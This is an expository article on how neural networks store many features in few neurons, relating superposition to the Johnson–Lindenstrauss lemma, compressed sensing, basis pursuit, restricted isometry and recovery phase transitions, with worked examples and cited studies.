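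Even so, k < d is too high a limit, because at k = d the typical interference is as large as the signal. Suppose that features are either on or off, and that a decoder counts a feature as on when its reading exceeds 1/2. All m readings must then have errors below 1/2. The largest of m roughly normal errors is about √(2 ln m) times the typical one, so the condition is √(2k ln(m)/d) < 1/2, which is again k < d/(8 ln m). The post's formula is about right for this task, but the logarithm comes from the number of features to be read on each input, not from the typical overlap of a pair.

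Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, makes a similar substitution with real models. The paper measures the cosine similarities between the vectors a language model assigns to its tokens (word pieces) and takes their mean plus two standard deviations as the model's tolerance ε. For Llama 2 7B, ε is 0.0645. The lemma then appears to allow about 277 directions, yet the model has 32,000 tokens, and Guha concludes that the lemma dramatically underestimates how efficiently trained models pack directions. But many pairs of vectors exceed this threshold, whereas the lemma's ε has to hold for every pair. The same calculation on random vectors in the model's 4,096 dimensions would give a tolerance of only 0.031, so the lemma would appear to allow even fewer directions, however many vectors one had drawn. The mismatch is therefore not evidence that training packs directions better than chance.

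### What the lemma does not provide

The guarantee covers a finite list of points fixed before W is drawn. With d = 12,288, the formula covers about 1.7 million inputs at once for ε = 0.1 and about 10²³ for ε = 0.2. It cannot cover every possible input when m exceeds d, because some different inputs then share the same activations, and someone who knows W can find them. The set of all k-sparse inputs is also infinite, so compressed sensing has to extend the lemma from a finite list to that whole set.

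Preserving distances is also different from recovering features. The lemma implies that W roughly preserves inner products, so ⟨wᵢ, Wx⟩ estimates xᵢ with an error of up to about ε|x|. If 100 features are active at strength 1, then |x| = 10, and at ε = 0.1 the error can be as large as the value being estimated.

Finally, the proof relies on W being random, and trained weights need not be. Guha measured the similarities between token vectors in dozens of language models. In one group, they cluster around zero, much as they do at random initialisation. In another, made up almost entirely of models that use the same matrix for input and output tokens, the average similarity is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Token vectors are only a stand-in for feature directions, but nothing in training forces either to keep the geometry of random vectors.

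### Compression between brain areas

Random projection also interests neuroscientists, because many brain pathways pass signals from a large group of neurons to a much smaller one. The optic nerve has about one fibre for every hundred photoreceptors. Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky proposed that random synapses could compress signals in this way while keeping similar inputs similar.

Real synapses restrict the matrix W, however. A neuron is nearly always either excitatory or inhibitory, so all the nonzero entries in its column must have the same sign. Each neuron also connects to only a few thousand others, so the columns are sparse. *Sparse sign-consistent Johnson–Lindenstrauss matrices* (Allen-Zhu, Gelashvili and colleagues, 2014) proves that random matrices can satisfy both restrictions and still preserve lengths. If δ is the allowed chance of failure on one input, the number of output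 neurons needed rises from order ln(1/δ)/ε² to order ln²(1/δ)/ε², and each input neuron needs about ln(1/δ)/ε connections. The paper also proves that no matrix with this sign restriction can do substantially better.

A small simulation compressed 1,000 random inputs from 3,000 dimensions to d dimensions, with d between 10 and 1,280. It compared ordinary random-sign matrices with matrices in which each column had about √d nonzero entries, all of the same sign. Quadrupling d roughly halved the error for both types, and the single-sign matrices did only slightly worse.

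The scheme fails with excitatory neurons alone, because d would have to be at least half of m for typical settings. Columns with no negative entries cannot have negative overlaps, so interference from many active neurons accumulates instead of cancelling. Allen-Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that inhibition is crucial to efficient compression. Their theorem removes an objection to random compression in the brain, but it doesn't establish that any actual pathway works this way.

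### Networks with the same features can look different

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard similarity measures can give near-zero scores to two networks that store the same features in different random directions, even though the networks should have similar geometry if random projections preserve distances. Representational similarity analysis, for example, takes the inner products between a network's activation vectors for every pair of inputs and correlates them with the corresponding inner products from another network. For uncorrelated features with mean zero and equal variance, the score is approximately the cosine similarity between the Gram matrices of the two networks' feature directions. If those directions are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the score for m features in d neurons is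 about d/(d + m + 1), which is about 0.09 for 1,000 features in 100 neurons.

The projection error that the lemma allows explains the low score. Across pairs of unrelated inputs, the cosine similarity of the feature values varies by about 1/√m. Projection adds an error of about 1/√d, which is larger when d is below m and independent in the two networks. The share of variance common to the two tables is therefore (1/m)/(1/m + 1/d), or d/(d + m). Although each distance is nearly right, the differences between distances are mostly noise. Inputs that differ by much more than the projection error, such as those in well-separated clusters, would keep more of their shared structure.

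Liu and colleagues checked the prediction with m = 1,000 features, between 2 and 64 of them active, and 200 random pairs of dictionaries at each setting. The scores followed the formulas closely. In a second simulation, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because the pairs with identical features were more heavily compressed. Comparing recovered features removed most of this distortion. When they trained a decoder on the true feature values, with m = 1,024 and k active features, the score stayed near 1 as long as the number of neurons d was above roughly k ln(m/k), which is 111 for k = 32.

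Liu and colleagues then compared 630 pairs of layers in the image models DINO and CLIP, using 50,000 images. For most pairs, one network's sparse autoencoder features predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. Superposition would produce this result, but the training method might also produce it. They trained the autoencoders jointly, so that each network's features also had to reconstruct the other network's activations, and gave them twice as many features as there were neurons. Some improvement would be likely even if neither network used superposition.

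## Recovering a sparse vector from few measurements

The decoder that Liu and colleagues trained needed roughly k ln(m/k) neurons to recover k active features out of m. That figure comes from compressed sensing, which began as a theory of measurement. A digital camera records millions of pixel values, then its software discards most of that information to compress the picture. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, and separately David Donoho, showed that a device could take far fewer measurements from the start, each a weighted sum of all the pixels. Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* showed that for certain classes of images with m pixels, about m^(1/4) measurements, multiplied by a power of ln(m), are enough.

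In superposition, the measurements are the d activations in h = Wx, and a decoder must recover the feature values x from h and W.

### When only one sparse explanation exists

Suppose two different k-sparse vectors x and y produce the same activations. Then W(x − y) = 0, and x − y has at most 2k nonzero entries, so some set of at most 2k feature directions is linearly dependent. Conversely, if 2k directions are linearly dependent, moving half the terms of the dependence equation to the other side gives two different k-sparse vectors with the same activations. Different k-sparse vectors therefore always produce different activations exactly when every set of 2k directions is linearly independent.

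Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, state this in terms of the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and normally distributed random directions have a spark of exactly d + 1 with probability 1. In a random dictionary for 12,288 neurons, two different sets of feature values with at most 6,144 active features each therefore cannot produce the same activations, however large m is.

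Finding the spark of a given dictionary requires a search through sets of columns, which is hopeless for large m. Donoho and Elad found a condition that needs only the coherence μ. Suppose that p directions are dependent, so that z₁w₁ + … + z_pw_p = 0, and number them so that z₁ is the largest coefficient in size. Taking the inner product with w₁ shows that z₁ equals minus the sum of the other terms zⱼ⟨w₁, wⱼ⟩, which is at most (p − 1)μ|z₁| in size. Hence p is at least 1 + 1/μ. No 2k directions can be dependent if 2k is smaller than that, which gives the condition

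k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

When m is many times d, this condition covers at most about √d/2 active features, because the Welch bound keeps μ close to 1/√d or larger. For 12,288 neurons, that limit is 55. A random dictionary of a million directions has a coherence of about 0.063, which lowers the limit to eight.

The √d limit does apply to some dictionaries. The 4,096 axes and the 4,096 directions with entries ±1/64 have a coherence of 1/64, so the condition guarantees uniqueness up to k = 32. For dictionaries made of two sets of perpendicular directions, Bruckstein and colleagues give the sharper condition k < 1/μ, which extends the guarantee to k = 63. The collision described earlier occurs at k = 64. In a random dictionary, by contrast, the gap between eight and 6,144 arises because coherence measures only pairs of directions.

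### Basis pursuit

Even when the sparse explanation is unique, finding it by trial and error is impractical, because there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten active features from a million. The general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every dictionary would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

Basis pursuit chooses the x that satisfies Wx = h with the smallest sum of absolute values, |x₁| + … + |xₘ|, rather than the one with the fewest active features. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

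Basis pursuit tends to find sparse solutions for a geometric reason. The vectors x that satisfy Wx = h form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. The vectors whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most r form a diamond in two dimensions and an octahedron in three, with corners on the axes. As r grows from zero, this shape first touches the flat set at the solution. The contact is usually at a corner, an edge or another low-dimensional face, where many coordinates are zero. Minimising the sum of squares would replace the octahedron with a sphere, which has no corners and usually touches the flat set at a point where no coordinate is zero.

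With the three colours in the plane, adding an equal amount t of every colour leaves the activations unchanged, so the candidates for pure red are (1 + t, t, t). The sum |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns (1, 0, 0). The least-squares solution is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), with all three colours active.

For equal amounts of red and green, the candidates are (1 + t, 1 + t, t). The correct answer, (1, 1, 0), has a sum of absolute values of 2. At t = −1 the candidate is (0, 0, −1), whose sum of absolute values is 1, so basis pursuit returns a negative amount of blue and no red or green. In general, subtracting the median of the three amounts from each of them minimizes the sum of absolute values. If negative amounts are not allowed, the most that can be subtracted is the smallest amount, which is zero here, so basis pursuit recovers the correct answer.

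| True amounts (red, green, blue) | Basis pursuit | Basis pursuit without negative amounts |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0, −0.4) | (1, 0.4, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 2/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 0, 0) | (1/3, 0, 0) |

Recovery fails at (1, 1, 0) because the negative blue is the sparsest explanation, not because the method uses absolute values. The coherence is 1/2, so the uniqueness condition covers only k = 1.

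The same condition, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, also guarantees that basis pursuit succeeds. Let x be the true vector and x + z any other solution, so that Wz = 0. Taking inner products with wᵢ as before shows that |zᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the absolute values of the other entries of z. Each |zᵢ| is therefore at most μ/(1 + μ) of the total, and the k entries of z at the active positions of x make up less than half of it. Moving from x to x + z can lower the sum of absolute values only at the active positions, and the total increase at the other positions is larger than any such decrease, so x has the smallest sum.

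Bruckstein and colleagues compared this guarantee with a simulation. They drew a random dictionary with d = 100 and m = 200 and tried 100 random sparse vectors at each value of k. The coherence was 0.424, so the condition covered only k = 1, but basis pursuit succeeded up to k = 26. The condition is a worst-case guarantee that must hold for every k-sparse input, whereas the simulation tested typical, randomly drawn inputs. For random inputs, recovery changes from success to failure at a sharp boundary that mathematicians can calculate. Worst-case guarantees can also cover values of k well beyond √d if they consider larger groups of directions instead of pairs.

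### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry constant δₛ of a dictionary is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)|x|² ≤ |Wx|² ≤ (1 + δₛ)|x|²

holds for every s-sparse x. The inequality is the one in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, but it now covers infinitely many vectors. The difference between two k-sparse vectors is 2k-sparse, so a small δ₂ₖ means that W roughly preserves the distance between any two of them.

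For directions of length 1, δ₂ equals the coherence μ. For larger groups of s directions, δₛ is at most (s − 1)μ, but this bound assumes that all the overlaps in a group add up in the worst way. Using it would give the √d limit again, so these constants need a direct estimate.

Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, proved that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector exactly if

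δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

The derivation of this number starts with the difference z between the basis pursuit solution and the true x, which satisfies Wz = 0. Let z₀ be the part of z at the k active positions, z₁ the part at the k other positions where z is largest in absolute value, z₂ the part at the next k, and so on. The solution's sum of absolute values is no larger than that of x, so the absolute values of z outside the active positions sum to no more than those inside. From z₂ on, no entry is larger in absolute value than the average absolute value in the block before it. These two facts imply that |z₂| + |z₃| + … is at most |z₀|.

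Restricted isometry also means that W keeps separate blocks nearly perpendicular. If u and v are k-sparse and have no active positions in common, then |⟨Wu, Wv⟩| ≤ δ|u||v|, where δ stands for δ₂ₖ. Since W(z₀ + z₁) = −W(z₂ + z₃ + …), it follows that

(1 − δ)|z₀ + z₁|² ≤ |W(z₀ + z₁)|² ≤ δ(|z₀| + |z₁|)|z₀| ≤ √2 δ|z₀ + z₁|².

Unless z is zero, this requires 1 − δ ≤ √2 δ, and therefore δ ≥ √2 − 1.

Foucart and Lai soon raised the threshold to 0.4531, according to *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009). The paper also cites examples by Davies and Gribonval in which δ₂ₖ is at or above 1/√2, about 0.707, and recovery of some k-sparse vector fails. Cai and Zhang later raised the threshold to 1/√2 by proving that any smaller value is enough.

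### Why random dictionaries satisfy the condition

*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) derives restricted isometry from the probability bound used to prove the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The proof extends that bound from a finite list of vectors to all 2k-sparse vectors.

For any fixed set of s positions, the unit vectors that are zero everywhere else form a sphere in s-dimensional space. This sphere contains a net of at most (12/δ)ˢ points such that every vector on the sphere lies within δ/4 of some net point. For a single net point q, the length |Wq| differs from 1 by more than δ/2 with probability at most 2e^(−cd), where c depends only on δ.

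The estimate then extends from the net to the whole sphere. Let 1 + A be the largest factor by which W stretches any vector supported on these positions. Any vector x on the sphere is the sum of a net point q and a remainder of length at most δ/4, so |Wx| is at most (1 + δ/2) + (1 + A)δ/4. This bound holds for every x, so A ≤ δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4, and therefore A ≤ δ. A similar step shows that |Wx| is at least 1 − δ.

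There are at most (em/s)ˢ sets of s positions. By the union bound, the chance that W fails on any of them is at most

2 exp(s[ln(em/s) + ln(12/δ)] − cd).

This is tiny once d exceeds a constant times s ln(m/s). With a random dictionary, basis pursuit can therefore recover every k-sparse vector when d is at least a constant times k ln(m/k). For a fixed m/k, the number of active features it can recover grows in proportion to d instead of √d.

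This proof has a poor constant, so it requires about 150,000 neurons for ten active features out of a million. The cruder coherence condition needs μ below 1/19, which random signs achieve with about 20,000 neurons. The advantage of restricted isometry is that its requirement grows more slowly with the number of active features. In practice, recovery needs far fewer measurements than either proof requires. In *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, Candès and Wakin (2008) describe a million-pixel image built from 25,000 wavelets, which are standard patterns of various sizes and positions. Basis pursuit reconstructed it perfectly from 96,000 measurements, close to the k ln(m/k) value of about 92,000. Candès and Wakin also mention a rule of thumb of four measurements per active entry.

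### Noise and weakly active features

Real activation vectors will not be exact sums of k directions. Suppose that h = Wx + e, where the noise e has length at most ε. Basis pursuit can allow for this by minimising the sum of absolute values over all x with |Wx − h| ≤ ε. Suppose also that x has more than k nonzero entries, and let τ be the sum of the absolute values of all but the k largest. Under the same condition, δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, Candès and Wakin give the error bound

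|x̂ − x| ≤ C₀τ/√k + C₁ε,

where x̂ is the solution. If δ₂ₖ is 1/4, then C₀ is at most 5.5 and C₁ at most 6. In one of their examples, with m = 512, d = 256 and k = 64, the noise was a fifth as long as the signal part of the measurements, and the error was about 1.3ε.

The bound is much weaker when many features are weakly active. Suppose 100 features have value 1 and 10,000 have value 0.001, and let k = 100. The weak values add up to τ = 10, so the bound allows an error of 5.5, more than half the length of x, even though the vector of weak values has a length of only 0.1. The guarantee may therefore not be useful for a layer, even if only a small number of features are strongly active on each input.

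Stability is also why the theory requires more than 2k measurements, even though 2k can be enough to determine a k-sparse vector uniquely. Candès and Wakin describe an algebraic method, related to Reed–Solomon codes, that recovers any exactly k-sparse vector from its first 2k Fourier coefficients. Tiny errors in those coefficients change the answer completely, so the method fails with measurements of ordinary precision.

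### Why the logarithm is necessary

Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues proved in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) that stable recovery needs on the order of k ln(m/k) measurements, whatever the dictionary and decoder. They counted recovery as stable if the sum of the absolute errors was at most a constant times τ.

The proof for a fixed dictionary compares volumes. It starts with a collection of vectors with k ones and zeros elsewhere, any two of which differ in at least k positions. The logarithm of the collection's size can be of order k ln(m/k). Around each vector, the proof places a small ball of perturbations whose entries have absolute values summing to at most γk, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C). If the images of two balls under W overlapped, the decoder would receive the same activations from both, and its single output would have to be close to both centres. The centres would then be less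 than k apart, which contradicts how they were chosen. So W maps the balls to separate regions.

All these regions fit inside the image of one larger ball of radius (1 + γ)k. In d dimensions, the larger image has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of each small one, so the collection contains at most (4 + 2C)ᵈ vectors. Taking logarithms gives the lower bound on d. For 100 active features out of a million and C = 2, the bound is 188 measurements, which is weaker than the 200 that uniqueness alone requires. Like the upper bound, it is much more useful for the rate of growth than for particular sizes.

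*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) notes that the bound holds however much computing power the decoder has. The bound also holds when W is drawn at random and the decoder may fail on each input with probability 1/4. Do Ba and colleagues needed a different proof for that case, because random perturbations of the kind used in the volume argument can be filtered out easily with only about k measurements. They encoded a long message in x by adding about ln(m) sparse vectors at increasing scales. A stable decoder can recover the largest vector, subtract it and continue with the next, so the d measurements must contain the whole message.

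The number of measurements includes a logarithmic factor because the encoding is linear. A nonlinear encoder could find the k largest entries of x and store their positions and values, which would take only about 2k numbers. The additive model of superposition rules this out, because each feature contributes the same direction regardless of which other features are active.

### Matching pursuit

Basis pursuit considers all m features at once. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds up the set of active features one at a time:

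1. Start with no features selected and set the residual r equal to h.
2. Take the inner product of r with every feature direction, and select the feature for which it is largest in size.
3. Recompute the values of all the selected features by least squares, so that their combined activations come as close as possible to h.
4. Subtract those activations from h to get the new residual. Stop if it is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

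For red with some green, (1, 0.4, 0), the first readings are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. If only positive readings count, the method selects red with a value of 0.8. The residual's readings are then 0, 0.3 and −0.3, so the method selects green. Least squares corrects the values to 1 and 0.4, and the residual is zero. If negative readings also counted, green and blue would tie at the second selection.

The method provably works under the same coherence condition as basis pursuit. If the strongest active feature has value a, its reading is at least a − (k − 1)μa, while an inactive feature's reading is at most kμa. The first bound is larger when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, so the method selects an active feature. The new residual is still a combination of the k active directions, so the argument applies again. The residual is also perpendicular to every direction already selected, so the method never chooses a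 feature twice and finds all k active features in k rounds. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) extends this result to a broader condition that covers both algorithms.

Outside that range, an early mistake can lead the greedy method to select too many features, because it never removes one. Bruckstein and colleagues cite examples in which it uses d features even though a sparse explanation exists. On their random vectors, though, it did slightly better than basis pursuit. With noise of length ε, their condition for selecting the right features allows ε/(μx_min) fewer active features, where x_min is the smallest active value. Even a single active feature must be more than twice as strong as the noise to meet it.

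Greedy selection is easiest when one feature stands out above the interference from the rest. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, found that greedy subtraction had an advantage on language-model activations, whose feature values fall steeply from the largest down. The difference between methods was smaller for vision models, whose feature values were more even.

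### Iterative thresholding

Iterative hard thresholding revises all the feature values at every step, so it can drop a feature that it selected by mistake. It starts from x = 0 and repeats the following:

1. Compute the residual h − Wx.
2. Take its inner product with every feature direction and add the results to the current feature values.
3. Keep the k values that are largest in size and set the rest to zero.

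For red with some green, setting negative values to zero as well gives successive estimates of (0.8, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.3, 0), (0.95, 0.3, 0) and (0.95, 0.375, 0). These approach the correct answer, (1, 0.4, 0).

Restricted isometry explains why the estimates converge. If the current error is e, step 2 produces the true x plus e − WᵀWe. Only the positions active in the true x, the old estimate or the new one matter, and there are at most 3k of them. On these positions WᵀW is close to the identity, and e − WᵀWe has length at most δ₃ₖ|e|. Keeping the k largest values can at most double this error. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most 2δ₃ₖ, so the method converges to the true x from any k-sparse starting point if δ₃ₖ is below 1/2. At δ₃ₖ = 1/4 the error at least halves in every round. Since random dictionaries achieve a small δ₃ₖ with d proportional to k ln(m/k), the number of measurements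 this method needs grows at the same rate as for basis pursuit.

A variant, iterative soft thresholding, doesn't require k as an input. Its third step moves every value towards zero by a fixed amount and sets to zero any value that would change sign. With small enough steps, this minimises ½|h − Wx|² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₘ|), a form of basis pursuit that tolerates noise. The penalty λ also shrinks the values of active features, so if one feature is active with value 1, the method returns 1 − λ.

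### Applying the guarantees to a network

All of these algorithms take W as an input. For a trained network, someone would first have to estimate the feature directions, and errors in those estimates would act as additional noise in h.

The directions also have to be well spread, which is hard to confirm because checking restricted isometry directly would mean examining every set of 2k columns. A single pair of directions with an overlap above 1/√2 is enough to violate even the best version of Candès's condition for every k, because δ₂ₖ is always at least μ. Networks may well contain such pairs, since Prieto and colleagues found that training gives overlapping directions to words that occur together. Recovery can still succeed on inputs that don't activate both members of a pair, but the worst-case theorem no longer guarantees it.

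The theorems don't limit the decoder's computation either. Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem with m unknowns for each activation vector, and the greedy and thresholding methods take many rounds. A neuron in the next layer, by contrast, only applies one simple function to one weighted sum. Garg and colleagues show that this restriction increases the number of neurons needed, which must grow almost as k² for a linear readout to work on every k-sparse input. Shi and colleagues observe that capacity bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, input distributions or permitted errors.

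The input being decoded must itself be sparse, and the activations may not show when it isn't. When basis pursuit decodes salmon pink, (1, 2/3, 2/3), as a dark red, the dark red reproduces the activation vector exactly, so the reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake.

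## The sharp boundary between recovery and failure

With a random dictionary of a million directions in 12,288 neurons, basis pursuit typically stops working at about 1,370 active features, far above the eight that the coherence condition guarantees. The limit can be stated this precisely because, in high dimensions, a small increase in the number of active features near it turns almost certain success into almost certain failure.

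### Two ratios and one curve

Two ratios determine whether recovery succeeds, d/m (neurons per feature) and k/d (active features per neuron). In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) mapped the boundary for m = 100 and m = 600. They ran 50 trials for each pair of ratios, each time drawing a random dictionary and a random k-sparse vector, running basis pursuit and checking whether it returned the original vector. Basis pursuit almost always succeeded on one side of a curve and almost always failed on the other.

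*Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) gives the curve's position at d/m = 0.5, for values of either sign and for values known to be non-negative. It also gives a lower threshold, below which one random dictionary works for every k-sparse vector at once.

| Largest k/d at d/m = 0.5 | Typical input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
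| Values of either sign | 0.3848 | 0.0894 |
| Non-negative values | 0.5581 | 0.1335 |

With 24,576 random directions in 12,288 neurons, basis pursuit can therefore typically recover up to about 4,730 active features of either sign, or 6,860 if none can be negative. Recovery is guaranteed for every input only up to about 1,100 active features, or 1,640 if none can be negative.

### Why the boundary exists: faces that survive projection

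The vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 form an octahedron in three dimensions and a similar shape, the cross-polytope, in m dimensions. A k-sparse vector whose entries' absolute values sum to exactly 1 lies on a face with k corners, one for each active feature and its sign. The dictionary W projects the cross-polytope into d dimensions.

If the face ends up on the surface of the projected shape, no vector with a smaller sum has the same activations, and basis pursuit returns the right answer. If the face ends up inside, a slightly smaller copy of the projected shape still contains the activation vector, so some other vector gives the same activations with a smaller sum, and basis pursuit returns a wrong answer.

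The three colours in the plane show both cases. W sends the octahedron's six corners to the corners of a regular hexagon, so basis pursuit always recovers a single active colour. But the octahedron has 12 edges and the hexagon has only six. The edge between red and negative blue maps to an edge of the hexagon, while the edge between red and green maps to a line through the interior, so basis pursuit fails on red plus green. If amounts can't be negative, a triangle replaces the octahedron. All three of its edges remain edges after projection, so basis pursuit recovers every mixture of two colours.

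In general, the fraction of faces that survive equals the fraction of sparse vectors that basis pursuit recovers. For dictionaries with normally distributed entries, geometers can calculate that fraction, and as m grows it approaches 1 below the curve and 0 above it.

### Calculating the curve

Amelunxen and colleagues derive the same curve in a way that also explains why the change is sudden. Let x be the true vector. Basis pursuit fails if adding some nonzero z to x leaves the activations unchanged (Wz = 0) and does not increase the sum of absolute values. The solutions of Wz = 0 form a randomly oriented subspace of dimension m − d. The directions in which a small enough step from x does not increase the sum form a cone, called the descent cone.

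If the cone were a subspace of dimension s, recovery would succeed when s ≤ d, because two randomly oriented subspaces of an m-dimensional space share only the origin when their dimensions add up to at most m. Amelunxen and colleagues show that a cone behaves in nearly the same way if s is its statistical dimension. This is the average squared length of the point in the cone nearest to g, where g is a random vector with m standard normal entries. For a subspace, the statistical dimension equals the ordinary dimension. For the cone of vectors with no negative entries, it is m/2, because each entry of g contributes its square when positive and zero when negative, which averages 1/2.

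For the descent cone, it is easier to measure the distance from g to the polar cone, the set of vectors at 90 degrees or more to everything in the descent cone. The average squared distance is the same number. A vector in the polar cone has entries of some size τ at the k active positions, with the same signs as x, and entries anywhere between −τ and τ elsewhere. An active position therefore contributes 1 + τ² on average, and an inactive one contributes only if |g| exceeds τ. For large m, the boundary is at

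d/m = min over τ of { (k/m)(1 + τ²) + (1 − k/m) · E[(|g| − τ)₊²] }

where g is now a single standard normal number, E denotes an average and the subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero. At d/m = 0.5 the best τ is about 0.88, and solving for k gives k/d = 0.3848. Replacing |g| with g gives the boundary for non-negative values.

When very few features are active, the inactive positions dominate unless τ is large enough to silence nearly all of them. This takes a τ² of about 2 ln(m/k), so the boundary is near d = 2k ln(m/k). Donoho and Tanner prove the limit in the form

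d ≈ 2k ln(m/d),

which agrees to leading order. For a million features in 12,288 neurons, the short formula gives about 1,400 active features. The full formula gives 1,370, or about nine neurons per active feature, and 1,590 for non-negative values. A guarantee for every input needs more than e ≈ 2.7 times as many neurons per active feature in this limit, apart from a change inside the logarithm. In this example it would cover at most about 590.

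### How sharp the boundary is

According to the theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues, recovery goes from success to failure over a range of neuron counts proportional to √m. As a share of d, this range shrinks like 1/√m when d/m is fixed. For 24,576 features in 12,288 neurons, the theorem guarantees at least 99 per cent success below roughly 4,000 active features and at most 1 per cent above roughly 5,500. The actual transition is much narrower, and a normal approximation puts nearly all of it within 150 active features of 4,730.

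The boundary is blurred in small systems. With d = 100 and m = 200, recovery has even odds at k = 38 according to the curve, but the same approximation gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 features. This explains why basis pursuit was reliable only up to k = 26 in the simulation described earlier.

### Does the dictionary have to be Gaussian?

The calculations assume normally distributed entries, but the result seems to hold much more widely. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, Donoho and Tanner (2009) tested eight other types of matrix. Some had independent entries that were either 0 or 1, either −1 or 1, or mostly 0. Others were randomly chosen rows of the highly ordered Fourier and Hadamard matrices. The experiment ran 2,948,000 optimisations.

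For every type of matrix, the points of 50 per cent success appeared to lie on the Gaussian curve. Statistical tests detected differences in small systems (m = 200), but these faded as m rose to 1,600. *Universality in polytope phase transitions and message passing algorithms* (2012) later proved that the boundary is the same for a broad class of random matrices.

Some matrices fall outside any such class. Donoho and Tanner mention the matrix of all ones, which gives every feature the same direction. Training could also produce groups of closely aligned directions, and these results don't establish where the boundary would then be. Still, the ordered matrices in the experiment suggest that a dictionary doesn't have to look random to follow the curve.

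The boundary also depends on the decoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested an accelerated form of iterative soft thresholding on synthetic data, using the true feature directions. Recovery jumped to nearly perfect at about d = 2k ln(m/k), and the jump became steeper as m grew. Sparse autoencoders showed no such jump, and their correlation with the true feature values stayed between 0.2 and 0.5, even with far more neurons than basis pursuit would need. *The Persian Rug* (2024) finds a similar difference in theory, where convex optimisation can reach zero error but a single linear map followed by a ReLU cannot.

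### The abrupt changes in toy models

Elhage and colleagues also found sharp boundaries, in their case between the solutions that training produces. In their simplest experiment, a network with one neuron had to represent two features. They varied how often the features were active and how heavily errors on the second feature counted. As these settings changed, the trained network switched abruptly between dropping one feature and giving both opposite directions on the same neuron. They noted that compressed sensing also has sharp transitions and called the parallel "suspicious", but they could not see how to connect the two.

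The earlier example of two features sharing a neuron shows what causes the switch if the features differ in importance. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, where I is at most 1. Ignoring biases, the expected loss is Ip/3 if the second feature is dropped and (1 + I)p²/6 if the two features share the neuron. If I = 0.1, sharing is better when p is below about 18 per cent. As p rises past that point, dropping the second feature becomes better, so its best weight jumps from −1 to 0.

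In the toy model, the error from sharing rises smoothly with p, even at the crossing. The jump occurs there because a different dictionary now has a lower loss. In compressed sensing, the dictionary is fixed and random, and the chance of recovering the whole vector changes abruptly. That change is sharp only when m is large, whereas the toy model already jumps with two features and one neuron.

The measured boundaries also depend on training. Shi and colleagues point out that the toy-model diagrams show the solutions that training reached, which may not be optimal. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives an example with 20 features and 20 neurons, where no feature needs to share. When each feature was active only 1 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of the features at first appeared to be in superposition because the networks had not trained for long enough. Rare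 features provide few training signals, so the networks take longer to learn them.

### Attempts to connect them

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) provide the closest link so far in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They trained the toy model with m = 10,000 equally important features, of which k̄ = 50 were active on average, and varied the number of neurons, d. In narrow networks, the features split into a group whose directions had substantial length and a group whose directions had almost zero length, even though all the features had the same statistics. As d grew, the share of features represented rose continuously until it reached 1 at a critical width proportional to k̄ ln(m/k̄), which is the compressed-sensing rate.

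They explain the critical width by comparing the error from dropping a feature with the error from keeping it. The error from dropping a feature does not depend on the network's width. Keeping it introduces interference with variance proportional to k̄/d. Suppressing this interference on inactive features requires a negative bias about √(2 ln(m/k̄)) times the typical interference, and the same bias distorts the values of active features. The resulting squared error per active feature is proportional to k̄ ln(m/k̄)/d. At the critical width, this error becomes comparable to the error from dropping the feature.

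The logarithm arises in much the same way in both problems. In the formula for basis pursuit, τ corresponds to the bias and has to be about √(2 ln(m/k)) to suppress the inactive positions. The transitions still differ, however. Above the critical width, the toy model's error falls only in proportion to 1/d, whereas basis pursuit becomes exact. The critical width of Guo and colleagues also contains a constant that depends on how much the values of active features vary. The boundary for basis pursuit doesn't depend on those values, because the signs and positions of the active features alone determine the face.

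Other work on trained autoencoders suggests that the distribution of values matters. *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (2024) found that when the nonzero entries are +1 or −1, the type of solution that training reaches changes sharply as sparsity varies. The paper's condition for such a change is never met when the nonzero entries are normally distributed. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) analyses a model in which exactly one feature is active on each input, so it cannot be used to test how a boundary moves with k.

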